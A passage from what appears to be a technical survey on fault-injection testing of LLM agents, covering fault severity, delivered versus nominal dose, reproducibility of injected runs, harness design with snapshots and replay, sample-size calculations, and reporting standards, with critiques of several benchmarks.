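*f*ᵢ = (1 − *r*ᵢ) + *c* √[ln(*V*ₚ + 1) / (*V*ᵢ + 1)].

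*V*ᵢ is the number of times the method has already branched from this state, and *V*ₚ is the same count for the state just before it. The first term is high where the next action is often wrong. The second is high for states the method has explored little, and the constant *c* sets its weight. The method picks the state with the highest score, restores it by replaying the earlier actions, and lets the agent continue.

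Suppose a successful run passes through three states in this order, with four sampled actions at each and *c* = 0.5:

| State | Right actions | Score at the start | Score after two branches from the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking read | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Search results read | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Flight 418 chosen | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The method branches twice from the search results, where the agent often picks the wrong flight. The score of the next state then rises to 0.25 + 0.5 √ln 3 ≈ 0.77, so the method branches once from that state. Its score then falls to 0.62, and the search results again have the highest score.

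Bu and colleagues use these states to find the agent's own mistakes, without injecting faults. An experimenter could inject faults at the same states, but a high score doesn't mean a fault would make a large difference. If the agent already chooses wrongly three times out of four, a false date can't lower its performance much further. A fault may have a larger effect at a state with a moderate score, which an experimenter could check by comparing faulted runs with clean continuations from the same state. The scores are also specific to one model, so the most fragile states for one agent may be easy for another.

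Guided selection finds weaknesses with few runs, but it doesn't estimate average reliability. Suppose an agent always recovers from a false date at nine of ten injection points and always fails at the tenth. A guided search that keeps testing the tenth point would find no recoveries, although the average recovery rate across all ten is 90%. Similarly, Netflix's 11 failures in about 200 experiments don't imply a failure rate of 5.5%, because the method chose those experiments for their potential to cause failures.

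Estimating the average requires a separate random sample of injection points, weighted by how often faults occur at each point in real use. Little is known about those weights. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that faults usually entered early, often before the step human annotators labelled decisive. However, a sample of failed runs leaves out every early fault the agents repaired, so it can't show how often early faults occur or how often agents recover from them.

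## Choosing how severe the fault is

A false departure time can be wrong by ten minutes or by a week, and it can appear in one search or in all of them. Benchmarks often use a single label for severity, such as "20%" or "heavy", but the label combines several settings that an experimenter can vary separately.

| Setting | Milder fault | More severe fault |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | The search shows flight 418 leaving ten minutes late | It shows the flight leaving on the wrong day |
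| Persistence | Only the next search is wrong | Every search is wrong |
| Number of faults | One false date | A false date, then a timeout during the booking |
| Share of the system affected | One tool returns the false date | Every tool that reads the timetable returns it |
| Visibility | An error message | A plausible wrong date |
| Reversibility | The agent can cancel a wrong booking for free | The ticket is non-refundable |

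A fault can be mild in one respect and severe in another. The two flipped bits that Rubey and colleagues put into a model's weights are a tiny error, but they persist for the whole run. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* has separate controls for what fails, how long it fails and which calls it affects. Of the faults used in that study, 91.3% were permanent, so its large losses mostly reflect tools that never recovered.

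Changing one setting can also change another. If a fault changes a £400 fare to £440, the fare still looks ordinary, but a change to £40,000 is easier to notice, so the larger error may do less damage.

### Severity and harm

The severity of a fault, which the experimenter sets, is different from the harm that results. A booking agent may do no harm during a complete outage if it tells the passenger about it, but it may buy a non-refundable ticket because it trusted a single wrong digit. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure harm from the outcome. A language model checks whether each run broke a rule, for example by charging the wrong amount, and gives the worst violation in the run a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight among the runs with a violation.

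*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) fixes the severity of each fault before any model runs. If severity were defined by the damage done, severe faults would do more damage by definition, and the same fault would have a different severity for each agent. The benchmark tests single tool calls, and alters the tool descriptions, the request, the returned result or the feedback about the call's execution. Each alteration has a strength score. A light fault uses one weak alteration, and heavier faults use stronger alterations or more of them. Software checks that the scores rise from light to medium to heavy.

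Across seven models, average success fell from 97.9% on clean tasks to 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1% at the three severity levels. However, the models handled some heavy execution failures better than lighter ones, because the heavy failures were explicit and the lighter ones were ambiguous.

A heavy fault can also make the task impossible. In one group of cases, the fault removed evidence from the tool's result. A human judge could recover at least part of the answer from the altered result in all 20 of the light cases checked, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. In 25 of the 48 medium cases, at least one of the seven models solved the task, but this happened in only one of the 48 heavy cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' failures were not caused by unsolvable tasks. That is reasonable for the light and medium cases, but low scores on the heavy ones may be weak evidence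 of the models' ability.

### A rate per call gives longer runs more faults

Many benchmarks set the number of faults by giving each call a probability of failing, so longer runs get more faults, as they do when the timing is drawn at random. If each call independently has a 10% chance of a fault, 52% of seven-call runs and 96% of 30-call runs have at least one, and the average number of faults per run rises from 0.7 to 3.

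A fixed chance of a fault on each call makes longer tasks look more fragile than they are. Suppose that chance is 10% and the agent recovers from 90% of faults, however long the task. Each call then has a 1% chance of ruining the run. The agent survives 0.99⁷ = 93% of seven-call runs and 0.99³⁰ = 74% of 30-call runs, although it handles each fault equally well in both.

If every run contains exactly one fault, an agent that recovers from 90% of faults would survive 90% of both short and long runs. This design is better for comparing how agents or tasks respond to a fault, but worse for predicting performance on a service that fails at a steady rate, because longer runs on such a service encounter more failures.

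*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a failure rate per tool call. Its agents fill the empty slots in a grid, such as a course timetable, and the experimenter controls how many slots and decoys there are (decoys are choices that fit a slot but break a rule for the whole grid). In one experiment, the harness rejected tool calls at random with probability 0%, 10% or 30%. The model's scores fell as the rate rose, and they fell most on tasks with many slots and decoys.

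But tasks with more slots also take more steps, so they receive more rejections. The tested model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, averaged 156 steps per task in the main experiment. If each step makes one call, a 10% rate would mean about 16 rejections in an average task. Rejecting the same number of calls in every task would show whether longer tasks are more sensitive or just receive more faults. The rejection experiment also used only one model and one of the six kinds of grid, with one task for each combination of slots and decoys.

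### Nominal and delivered dose

The *nominal dose* is the fault rate that the experimenter sets, and the *delivered dose* is what reaches the agent. The injector that Rabanser and colleagues describe shows how far apart they can be. The paper tests 15 models on two benchmarks with a nominal rate of 20%. Its printed code works like this:

1. For each call, decide with probability 20% to inject a fault, and choose its type.
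2. Before returning anything, make up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.
3. If an attempt succeeds, run the call normally and return the real result.
4. If all three fail, return the fault.

All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only 10.5% of the planned faults would reach the agent, affecting 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls. For the other 89.5% of planned faults, the agent would receive the correct result at most 0.3 seconds late. The chance of at least one fault reaching the agent in a seven-call run would be 14%, compared with 79% at the nominal 20% rate.

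In the accompanying text, "the agent may retry the operation", but the agent has no such choice in the printed code. If the agent does the retrying, it sees the fault first, so faults reach it on close to 20% of calls. The text and the code can't both be right, and the printed code may be a simplification of the software that ran.

The difference matters for the paper's result. Most models did almost as well with faults as without them, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. If the code ran as printed, the models may have encountered very few failures. One benchmark has 26 tasks, so at ten calls per task, a full pass would deliver five or six faults. Ninety percent of the planned faults are explicit errors such as timeouts, so a truncated, malformed or empty result would appear about once every two passes.

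Experimenters can log each fault that reaches the agent and report that count beside the nominal rate. The log has to include silent faults, such as truncated results, stale data and changed formats. *ReliabilityBench* counts only explicit errors as faults encountered, although silent faults make up half of its fault mix.

### Drastic faults and harmful faults

AgentChaos, a framework by Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues (2026), alters the language model's own responses before the agent's software receives them. It has six basic types of fault:

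| Class | Types | What the agent's software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Server error, timeout | An explicit failure |
| Omission | Empty response, truncated response | Nothing, or the response cut at 30% of its length |
| Value | Garbled characters, wrong format | A response with damaged content |

In IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, each type of fault can occur once, on every call, on each call with 30% probability, or on the first three calls. According to its code repository, the software then drops runs in which the fault never took effect.

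The experiments covered five agent systems and four models, mostly on programming and mathematics problems. Truncating responses lowered success the most, although it was not the most drastic fault. The systems generally detected server errors and timeouts and tried again, but they accepted truncated and empty responses as valid and passed them on to later steps. Diagnostic methods applied to the finished runs correctly identified truncation only 4.3% of the time.

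This supports treating visibility as a separate part of severity, but the faults compared also differ in how much of the response is lost. A retry after a single server error recovers the whole response, while an unnoticed truncation loses 70% of it. Silent faults are also not always worse. Garbled characters produce no explicit error, yet according to the AgentChaos package documentation, they were the only fault in the response text that lowered success by less than seven percentage points. AgentChaos also has a version of truncation that sets the standard flag for a response cut off at its length limit. Comparing truncated responses with and without this flag would isolate the effect of visibility.

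The structure of the agent system also affected the losses. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder lost 48.6 points on a set of programming problems, while three other systems lost 18.5 to 24.2. MapCoder passes its work through a fixed series of stages, and one lost response can remove a whole stage, so the same fault affects a larger share of the system. The table on the project's page shows that MapCoder did worst with all four models, but it contradicts the page's claim that the full ranking stayed the same. EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2.

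The largest reported losses are hard to compare. Faults on every call caused losses of up to 62.4 points, and a single early fault caused losses of up to 83.9. Faults on every call include the early one, so they should do at least as much damage. The two figures presumably cover different faults or average over different sets of faults.

### Combining faults

Experimenters can also raise severity by injecting two different faults into one run. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs, such as a confusing tool description with a result that contains competing answers. They found that a pair usually did more damage than the harsher of its two faults did alone, and concluded that the effect of a pair can't be predicted from single-fault results.

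The harsher fault alone is a low bar, however. Two faults that act independently would also do more damage together than either does alone, and their combined success rate would be roughly the product of the separate rates. The published averages allow a rough check:

| Average success (%) | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Milder fault alone | 88.7 | 72.2 |
| Harsher fault alone | 62.1 | 29.2 |
| Both, if they act independently | 55 | 21 |
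| Both, as measured | 44.8 | 20.0 |

At medium severity, the pairs of faults did about ten points more damage than they would have if the faults acted independently, but at heavy severity the damage was close to what independence predicts. So the average across pairs is more predictable than the paper suggests, at least for heavy faults.

Individual pairs of faults can behave differently. At one of the two levels, combining a vague tool description with distracting details in the request gave a success rate 11.4 points higher than the harsher fault alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that scores were already near the bottom or that the combination made the problem more obvious. An experimenter interested in a particular pair still has to test it.

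### Several levels instead of one

A *dose-response curve* shows how performance changes as one severity setting increases. A single setting can miss a steep fall. Suppose the harness tries every failed call up to three times, and each attempt fails independently with probability *p*. The call fails for good with probability *p*³. In a run of 30 calls, the chance of at least one permanent failure is

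1 − (1 − *p*³)³⁰,

which is 3% when *p* is 10%, 56% when it is 30%, and 98% when it is 50%. A test at 10% would make the agent look almost immune to failures, and a test at 50% would make it look helpless. StressWeb's random click failures, for example, come at only one probability.

ReliabilityBench defines graded levels, but the types of fault change along with the rate:

| Level | Calls with a fault (%) | Types of fault |
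|---|---|---|
| Light | 7.5 | Timeouts, delays, empty responses |
| Medium | 17.5 | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial responses, changed formats, stale data |
| Heavy | 27.5 | Timeouts, dropped connections, permanent rate limits, partial responses, changed formats, cascading failures |

A drop in performance from the light level to the heavy one could come from more faults or from worse ones. The experiments used only the medium level and a fault-free one, so they don't show how performance changes between or beyond those two points.

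A separate test at the medium level compared types of fault, with 80 runs per condition. Agents succeeded in 75 runs (93.75%) with only rate limits, 77 (96.25%) with a mixture, 78 (97.5%) with only partial responses and 79 (98.75%) with only timeouts. The paper concludes that rate limits reduce success the most, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A better design keeps the types of fault fixed, changes one setting at a time, and plots performance against the amount of fault actually injected. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* uses six fault rates and treats the top two, 40% and 50%, as a high-stress range. But its random draws depend on the rate, so a call that fails at 10% may succeed at 20%. To avoid this, an experimenter can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each call, keep it the same at every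 rate, and inject a fault whenever the number is below the rate. Every fault at a low rate then also occurs at higher rates, as long as the runs make the same calls.

The main objection is the number of runs required. Testing every combination of the six settings at four levels each would take 4⁶ = 4,096 conditions. Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline takes only 19, but each condition still needs repeated runs. Rubey and colleagues used 15 to 25 faulted runs and 8 to 13 clean runs per task, which came to 6,814 runs across 218 tasks for a single size of fault.

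The time and money needed to test several severity levels depend on the tasks. ReliabilityBench's 1,280 short simulated runs cost less than $10 in total, whereas a long coding task can take hours. An experimenter can also spread a fixed number of runs over several levels. At a success rate near 50%, 100 runs at one level give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, while 25 runs at each of four levels give about 20 points each. But a curve fitted to all 100 runs across the four levels can reveal a steep fall in success that testing a single level would miss. A small pilot can first identify the range of severity in which the agent succeeds only some of the time.

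Testing one severity level is enough when the question concerns only that level, such as whether a new version of an agent still handles a single timeout during a payment.

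## Harness designs that make injected runs repeatable

To compare severity levels, or the same agent before and after a fix, an experimenter has to produce the same fault again under the same conditions. An injected run can be repeatable in three ways:

- **The same fault fires.** It enters at the same point with the same content.
- **The same world state returns.** The files, databases and applications start exactly as they did before.
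- **The model produces the same output.** An identical prompt gets an identical response.

The experimenter's software controls the fault and the world state, so both can repeat exactly. In the flight example, the harness can start every run from the same copy of the airline's database and put the same false date into the second flight search. But the fault fires only if the agent makes a second search, which depends on the model's output. That output usually can't be repeated exactly when the model runs on a company's servers.

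### Why the same prompt can get different responses

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random. Setting the *temperature* to 0 makes the software always take the most probable token, and fixing a *seed* makes the random picks repeat. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only these random picks. Differences in the arithmetic between runs need other remedies.

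Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains where those differences come from. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. An identical batch gives an identical result, but no user controls how many other people are sending requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In an agent's run, that token may be part of a tool call, and a different call changes the rest of the run.

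Experimenters who run an open-weight model themselves can use software whose results don't depend on how requests are batched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. This mode can be slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch through the slower calculations, and the server's output per second fell by 56%.

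Even when a server handles one request at a time, repeated runs can differ because of *prefix caching*, in which the server keeps its calculations for the part of a prompt it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks with a temperature of 0, a fixed seed and no other requests on the server. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. With caching on, a 7-billion-parameter model took a different path in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% after its weights were compressed from 16 bits to four. Agents are especially exposed to this because they resend their whole transcript at every step and most servers cache by default. Restoring the cache to the same state made the cached runs repeat exactly too. An experimenter can therefore turn caching off, or reset the cache and send the same requests in the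 same order.

The hardware also has to match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's responses even at temperature 0.

With a hosted model, the provider controls all of this. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that requests with the same seed, settings and "system fingerprint" (a code for the current model and server configuration) give mostly identical outputs. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that the seed setting is missing from one of the company's interfaces and deprecated in the other. Some models don't accept a temperature of 0. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration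 guide* tells developers to remove the temperature setting because it causes an error, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 rejects any value other than the default.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, the hosted model DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed faults in recorded runs at temperature 0. When it was asked again, its top diagnosis changed in 48% of cases, but overall accuracy moved by no more than one percentage point. Experimenters using a hosted model can therefore aim for a success rate that others can reproduce over many runs, even if individual runs don't repeat.

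### Six places for the injecting code

Where experimenters place the injecting code determines which faults they can create and which agents they can test. The placement matters most for *closed agents*, whose code the experimenter can't edit, such as commercial coding assistants.

| Position | What it can alter | Can it test a closed agent? | What might reveal the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript builder, the code that assembles the prompt | Any message, action or result in the history | Rarely, since the product assembles its own prompt | Events that contradict the world state, or text unlike the model's own |
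| Tool wrapper, inside the agent's program | The arguments and results of the wrapped tools | No | Error text that mentions the injector; an unwrapped tool that returns the true value |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Calls, results and tool descriptions | Yes, if users can connect their own tools | Labels on faulty responses; built-in tools that bypass the gateway |
| Model-API transport, the code that exchanges messages with the model | The model's responses before the agent's software receives them | Only if the experimenter can modify or redirect that connection | A response that breaks off although its status says it is complete |
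| Network proxy | Web pages, delays and connection errors | Yes, if the agent's browser or system accepts the proxy's certificate | An unfamiliar certificate |
| File system or virtual machine | Files, processes, permissions, disk space and the clock | Yes, if the agent runs on the experimenter's machine | Modification times, backup copies and leftover injector files |

An agent with a command line can often get around faults injected near the top. If a wrapper corrupts the "read file" tool, the agent may print the same file with a shell command and see the true content. A change to the file itself affects both routes. Faults at the lower positions are less selective, though, and a full disk or a slow network can also disrupt the harness or the agent's connection to its model. WAREX, the proxy that delays or replaces web pages, avoids some of this disruption by matching particular web addresses.

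Some injectors label the faults they inject. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* adds a header to each faulty response as a safeguard against misuse. The one in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* marks the fault in the affected call's ordinary log. These labels help the experimenter, but the harness has to keep them out of the model's prompt and any file the agent can open.

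### Wrapping the tools or the model

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) wraps the point where an agent's program calls a tool, and leaves the agent and its tools unmodified. A text file lists the experiments, one per line. Each run starts in a fresh process so that nothing carries over from the last one, and the harness passes the same seed to every component that accepts one. The study ran every combination of five short tasks, five faults and three OpenAI models three times, for a total of 225 runs. Every fault lasted for the whole run.

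A repeatable fault did not always reach the agent. One fault made a tool hang indefinitely. Fifteen of the 45 runs with this fault still ended with the right answer, and in all 15 the agent had never called the blocked tool. Nine of these 15 runs came from o3 and three from GPT-4. Over the whole study, o3 had 11 more correct runs than GPT-4, so runs in which the fault never triggered account for six of that difference.

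In ChaosLLM, the wrapper raised its own custom error when a tool was supposed to be unreachable, and the smallest model repeated the raw error text to the user in five runs. If such a message contains a word like "chaos", the agent can infer that it is in a test. Copying the error text of a real service avoids this.

AgentChaos, a framework from IntelligentDDS, damages the model's responses in transit. According to the project's website, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, it intercepts the function that sends web requests in a common Python library, so the same code works with any agent framework that uses this library and an OpenAI-compatible interface. For every call to the model, it logs the original response, the altered one and whether a fault was applied. It has 65 preset faults: 48 that cover six fault types, each with two targets (the text or the tool call) and four schedules;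 eight combined faults; and nine that test different positions in the run.

A fault at this position can become part of the history, because the agent's software normally adds the altered response to the transcript, where the model later reads it as its own. If the injector changes the arguments of a tool call, the software then executes the wrong call, much as in Gurram's experiment. To test only how the agent handles a bad connection, an experimenter should therefore inject an error or a delay instead.

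### Recording a clean run and changing one response

*AgentCheck* pairs each faulted run with a clean one by recording the tools' responses:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and the harness saves each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call.
2. The agent starts the task again. When it makes a call that matches a saved one, the harness returns the saved response.
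3. At one chosen call, the harness alters the saved response before returning it.
4. If the agent makes a call that has no match, the harness sends it to the real tool.
5. The experimenter can add a possible fix, such as automatic retries, and run the task a third time with the same fault.

This keeps the tools' responses the same in both runs, as long as the agent makes the same calls. The model's output can still differ, because the model generates the whole run again and may take different steps before the fault.

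The researchers checked for variation between runs by rerunning 36 of their 120 scenarios. All 36 had the same pass-or-fail result and the same type of recovery, so they concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because zero changes in 36 reruns is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, or nearly ten of the 120 scenarios. Two of the five agents were only seven scenarios apart, passing 89 and 96, so variation of that size could matter.

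Tool calls that change data cause a further problem. Suppose the clean run moves the booking from Friday to Sunday in the real database. If the faulted run takes a different path and looks up the booking, the real tool returns Sunday before this agent has moved anything. Restoring the original database first creates the opposite error, because the agent can receive a saved response confirming the move while the database still contains Friday. The paper recommends live comparisons only with read-only or isolated tools. For tasks that change data, the harness should restore the database and execute the agent's calls again instead of returning saved successes.

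Repeating an identical fault helps test fixes. Llama 3.3 70B passed three of ten timeout scenarios without automatic retries and all ten with them. With outdated data, it passed four without retries and three with them. Retries worked for timeouts because the fault affected only one call, so they might not help against a longer outage.

### Checking that the fault left a trace

*When Agentic Executions Fail* places injectors at the boundaries between an agent and its tools, its model, its safety checks and other agents. A configuration specifies the boundary, the condition that activates the fault (such as the input and the call number) and the operation, such as delaying a response or sending a task to the wrong agent. The researchers injected ten types of fault into five applications and produced 250 faulted runs and 25 clean ones.

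A program compared each faulted run with a clean run of the same input and checked for the expected sign of the fault. For example, a forced loop had to produce at least three identical calls, and an oversized response had to be more than 1.3 times as long as the clean one. When a case failed, the researchers repaired the injector rather than dropping the case, which avoids keeping only the easiest faults to inject.

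The comparison also shows when a fault is too small to detect. A 15-second delay added to a tool call lengthened the call by a median of 15.0 seconds. The same delay added to a message between agents changed the measured time by −3 to +26 seconds, because that measurement includes the other agent's work. The injector worked each time, but ordinary variation often hid the delay.

All agents in these runs used the same local model at temperature 0, and the paper attributes the differences between clean and faulted runs to the fault. Temperature 0 alone doesn't justify this, as the caching experiment showed. One of the applications drafts chapters in parallel, so its requests may share batches. A second clean run of each input would show how much the runs differ without a fault.

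### Faults that repeat offline

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) makes the faults and the world state repeatable by using no live services. Its 6,800 tasks run on simulated databases, document searches, files and calendars. Each task's record contains the starting state, success conditions, limits on steps and retries, and a fault plan. The plan can trigger a fault based on the tool, the call number, a pattern in the arguments or a seeded probability. Each task has its own seeded random numbers, and the release includes checksums for detecting changes to the files.

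Sigdel and Baral say that a fixed seed makes every run exactly replayable. This holds for the three agents they tested, which follow written rules and contain no language model. If an agent used a language model, the simulators and the fault plan would still repeat, but the agent's calls might not.

Two agents run with the same seed can still meet different faults. If the harness takes its random numbers from a list in order, one extra call changes the number that every later call gets. The harness can avoid this by calculating each number from the seed, the task, the tool's name and the call number.

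A test can also be exactly repeatable but unfair. None of the three agents completed any task with a rate limit or an authorization fault, and rerunning those tasks can't show whether they are possible. Showing that a task is possible requires a demonstrated solution with the fault in place, much like the witness in SSCBench's admission rule.

### Snapshots, action replay and branches

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the world state. A copy of the disk restores files but not running programs, while a snapshot of a whole virtual machine can include memory and restore both. Neither can undo an email that has left the machine or a payment made through an outside service, so the harness should replace outside services with simulated ones that it can also save and restore.

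Action replay needs only one snapshot, from the start of the task. It takes less storage but more time, and each replayed action can produce a different state than it did originally. ReTRACE requires several successful replays, which catches many of these differences. Comparing a hash (a short code calculated from the data) after each action also shows where the first difference occurred.

For a run to *branch* into clean and faulted continuations, the saved copy has to include the transcript, the databases, the simulated clock and the harness's counters. If it omits the count of flight searches, for example, a fault meant for the second search may fire again at the third. Each branch also needs its own copy of the world, or one branch could book the last seat before the other gets to it.

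Branching works well with hosted models because it doesn't require the model to repeat itself before the injection point. It also works with models that reject edited histories, since only the newest tool result differs. After the branch, the model's responses vary again (Kraishan's clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time), so each branch needs several continuations.

### What breaks a replay

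Snapshots and recordings fail when something outside them affects the run.

| Source of change | How it can break the replay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | "Next Sunday" becomes a different date, or a login expires | Start a simulated clock at the same time in every run |
| Software updates | A library behaves differently, or a button moves | Fix all versions and block automatic updates |
| Notifications | A pop-up covers the target of a recorded click | Turn notifications off, or schedule them as part of the task |
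| Live websites | Prices, pages and search results change | Use a local copy of the site or recorded responses |
| Simulated users | A model playing the passenger answers differently | Reuse the recorded messages up to the injection point, then use scripted answers or several runs |
| Random identifiers | A recorded action refers to a booking number that no longer exists | Seed the generator, or translate old identifiers into new ones |

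These remedies make the test more repeatable but can also make it less realistic. A recorded website contains only the pages that someone visited during the recording. If a fault makes the agent look for another source, it may need a page that exists on the real site but not in the recording, and the experimenter could mistake this for a failure to recover. A working local copy of the site is better for such tests. The simulated clock should start at a fixed time but keep running, because timeouts and waiting don't work if the clock is stopped.

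### A small harness in pseudocode

This invented harness changes the date in one flight search and compares a clean and a faulted continuation:

```
choose_search(seed, task):               # seeded fault schedule
    return 1, 2 or 3, calculated from hash(seed, task)

run_pair(agent, task, seed):
    k = choose_search(seed, task)
    restore(starting_snapshot[task])
    let agent work until it requests its k-th flight search
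    if agent finishes first:
        log("untriggered", task, seed, k)
        return

    truth  = run the flight search
    saved  = copy(transcript, database, files, clock, counters)
    prefix = hash(saved)

    for branch in ["clean", "faulted"]:
        restore(saved)
        stop with an error if hash(current state) != prefix
        result = truth
        if branch == "faulted": result = change_date(truth, seed)
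        add result to the transcript
        log(branch, task, seed, k, prefix, truth, result)
        let agent continue
        log("delivered") when the model's next prompt contains result
        log(final state, score)

self_test(task, seed):
    script = fixed program that searches three times, then stops
    run run_pair(script, task, seed) twice
    check that the two logs are identical
    check that the clean result equals truth
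    check that the faulted result differs from truth
    check that neither branch changed the airline's records
```

The seed and the task determine which search gets the fault, so the choice doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent may never make that search, and the log includes the runs in which it doesn't.

The harness logs "delivered" separately because a fault can fire without reaching the model, for example if the program crashes before the next prompt. The *prefix hash* covers everything the two branches should share. If a background process has changed one row of the database, the hashes differ and the harness stops. The hash can't detect changes in state it doesn't cover, such as the cache on the model's server.

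The self-test replaces the model with a fixed script, so any difference between its two runs must come from the harness or the environment. Because the script sends nothing to a model, the harness should treat a result in this test as delivered when the script receives it. A real harness would repeat the last loop to get several continuations of each branch, in random order so that a change at the provider doesn't affect one branch more than the other.

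### How many runs

Suppose an agent completes 70% of clean runs, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a fall to 55%. A common standard is a two-sided 5% significance level with 80% *power*, which means that a real fall of this size would produce a significant result 80% of the time. The number of independent runs in each arm (clean or faulted) is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

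= 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 160.

That makes 320 runs in total. With 50 in each arm, the power would be only about 35%, so the experimenter would probably miss the fall. These numbers assume that the fault reaches every run in the faulted arm. If it triggers in only 71% of runs, as Kraishan's missing tool did, the experimenter has to start about 225 runs to get 160 with the fault, and dropping the runs without it can bias the comparison.

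Pairing can reduce the number. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which only the faulted run fails, and *c* the share in which only the clean run fails. The number of pairs is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

If the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, *b* is 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315 and *c* is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165. The answer is again 160, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. If both runs tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones, *b* might be 0.20 and *c* 0.05, and about 80 pairs are enough. By the same calculation, pairing would have saved about 40% of the runs in Gurram's experiment with swapped arguments.

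Repeating a few tasks many times shows how the agent does on those tasks, but little about how it does on others. Using the same tasks with and without the fault removes differences in their difficulty, but the fault may still do much more harm in some tasks than in others. If its effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average effect over 12 tasks can't fall below 20/√12 ≈ 5.8 points, however often the experimenter repeats them. Detecting a 15-point fall with 80% power requires a standard error of at most about 15/2.8 ≈ 5.4 points, so 12 tasks are too few. UndoBench had this problem because its hundreds of pairs came from only 12 workflows.

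The experimenter should add tasks before adding repetitions, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between tasks. Repetitions are still useful for finding out whether a particular fault makes the agent fail every time or only sometimes, but they add nothing if the model's output repeats exactly. To estimate a success rate with a local model, the experimenter should use a different seed for each repetition and record it. Fully repeatable output is more useful for finding the cause of a particular failure.

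### What another researcher needs

To rerun an injected experiment, someone else needs more than the prompts and the name of the model. The report or its accompanying files should record:

- **The model.** For a hosted model, this means the exact version, the provider, the dates of the runs, every setting and any system fingerprint. For a local one, it means a checksum of the weights, their numerical precision, the serving software, the hardware, and the batch and cache settings.
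- **The agent and harness.** The code version, instructions, tool descriptions, limits on steps and time, and automatic retries can all affect recovery.
- **The starting state.** This includes snapshots with their hashes, software versions, the clock, and any recorded websites or user messages.
- **The fault.** The report should give the injector's position, the rule for choosing the injection point, the seed, the exact change and its persistence.
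- **Each run's log.** The log needs the true and altered results, the prefix hash, whether the fault fired and whether it reached the model. It should include untriggered, crashed and excluded runs, with the reason for each exclusion.
- **The scoring and the sample.** Readers need the scoring code, the version and instructions of any model used as a judge, the number of tasks, the runs per task and the way the runs were paired.

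Jarmak similarly advises developers to record every run as a structured, replayable trace. Other researchers can then use the trace to check the scoring even after the provider withdraws the model, though they cannot generate new runs with that model.

Even while the model is available, a published transcript may not reproduce the original conditions. Anthropic now ties the encrypted reasoning of several Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, to the account that created it. If an unlinked account sends the transcript back, the interface drops the reasoning and continues without an error. A second laboratory would then be testing the agent without its earlier reasoning, and might not realise it. To allow a fair comparison, the original researchers can also run some clean and faulted branches without that reasoning and publish those results separately.
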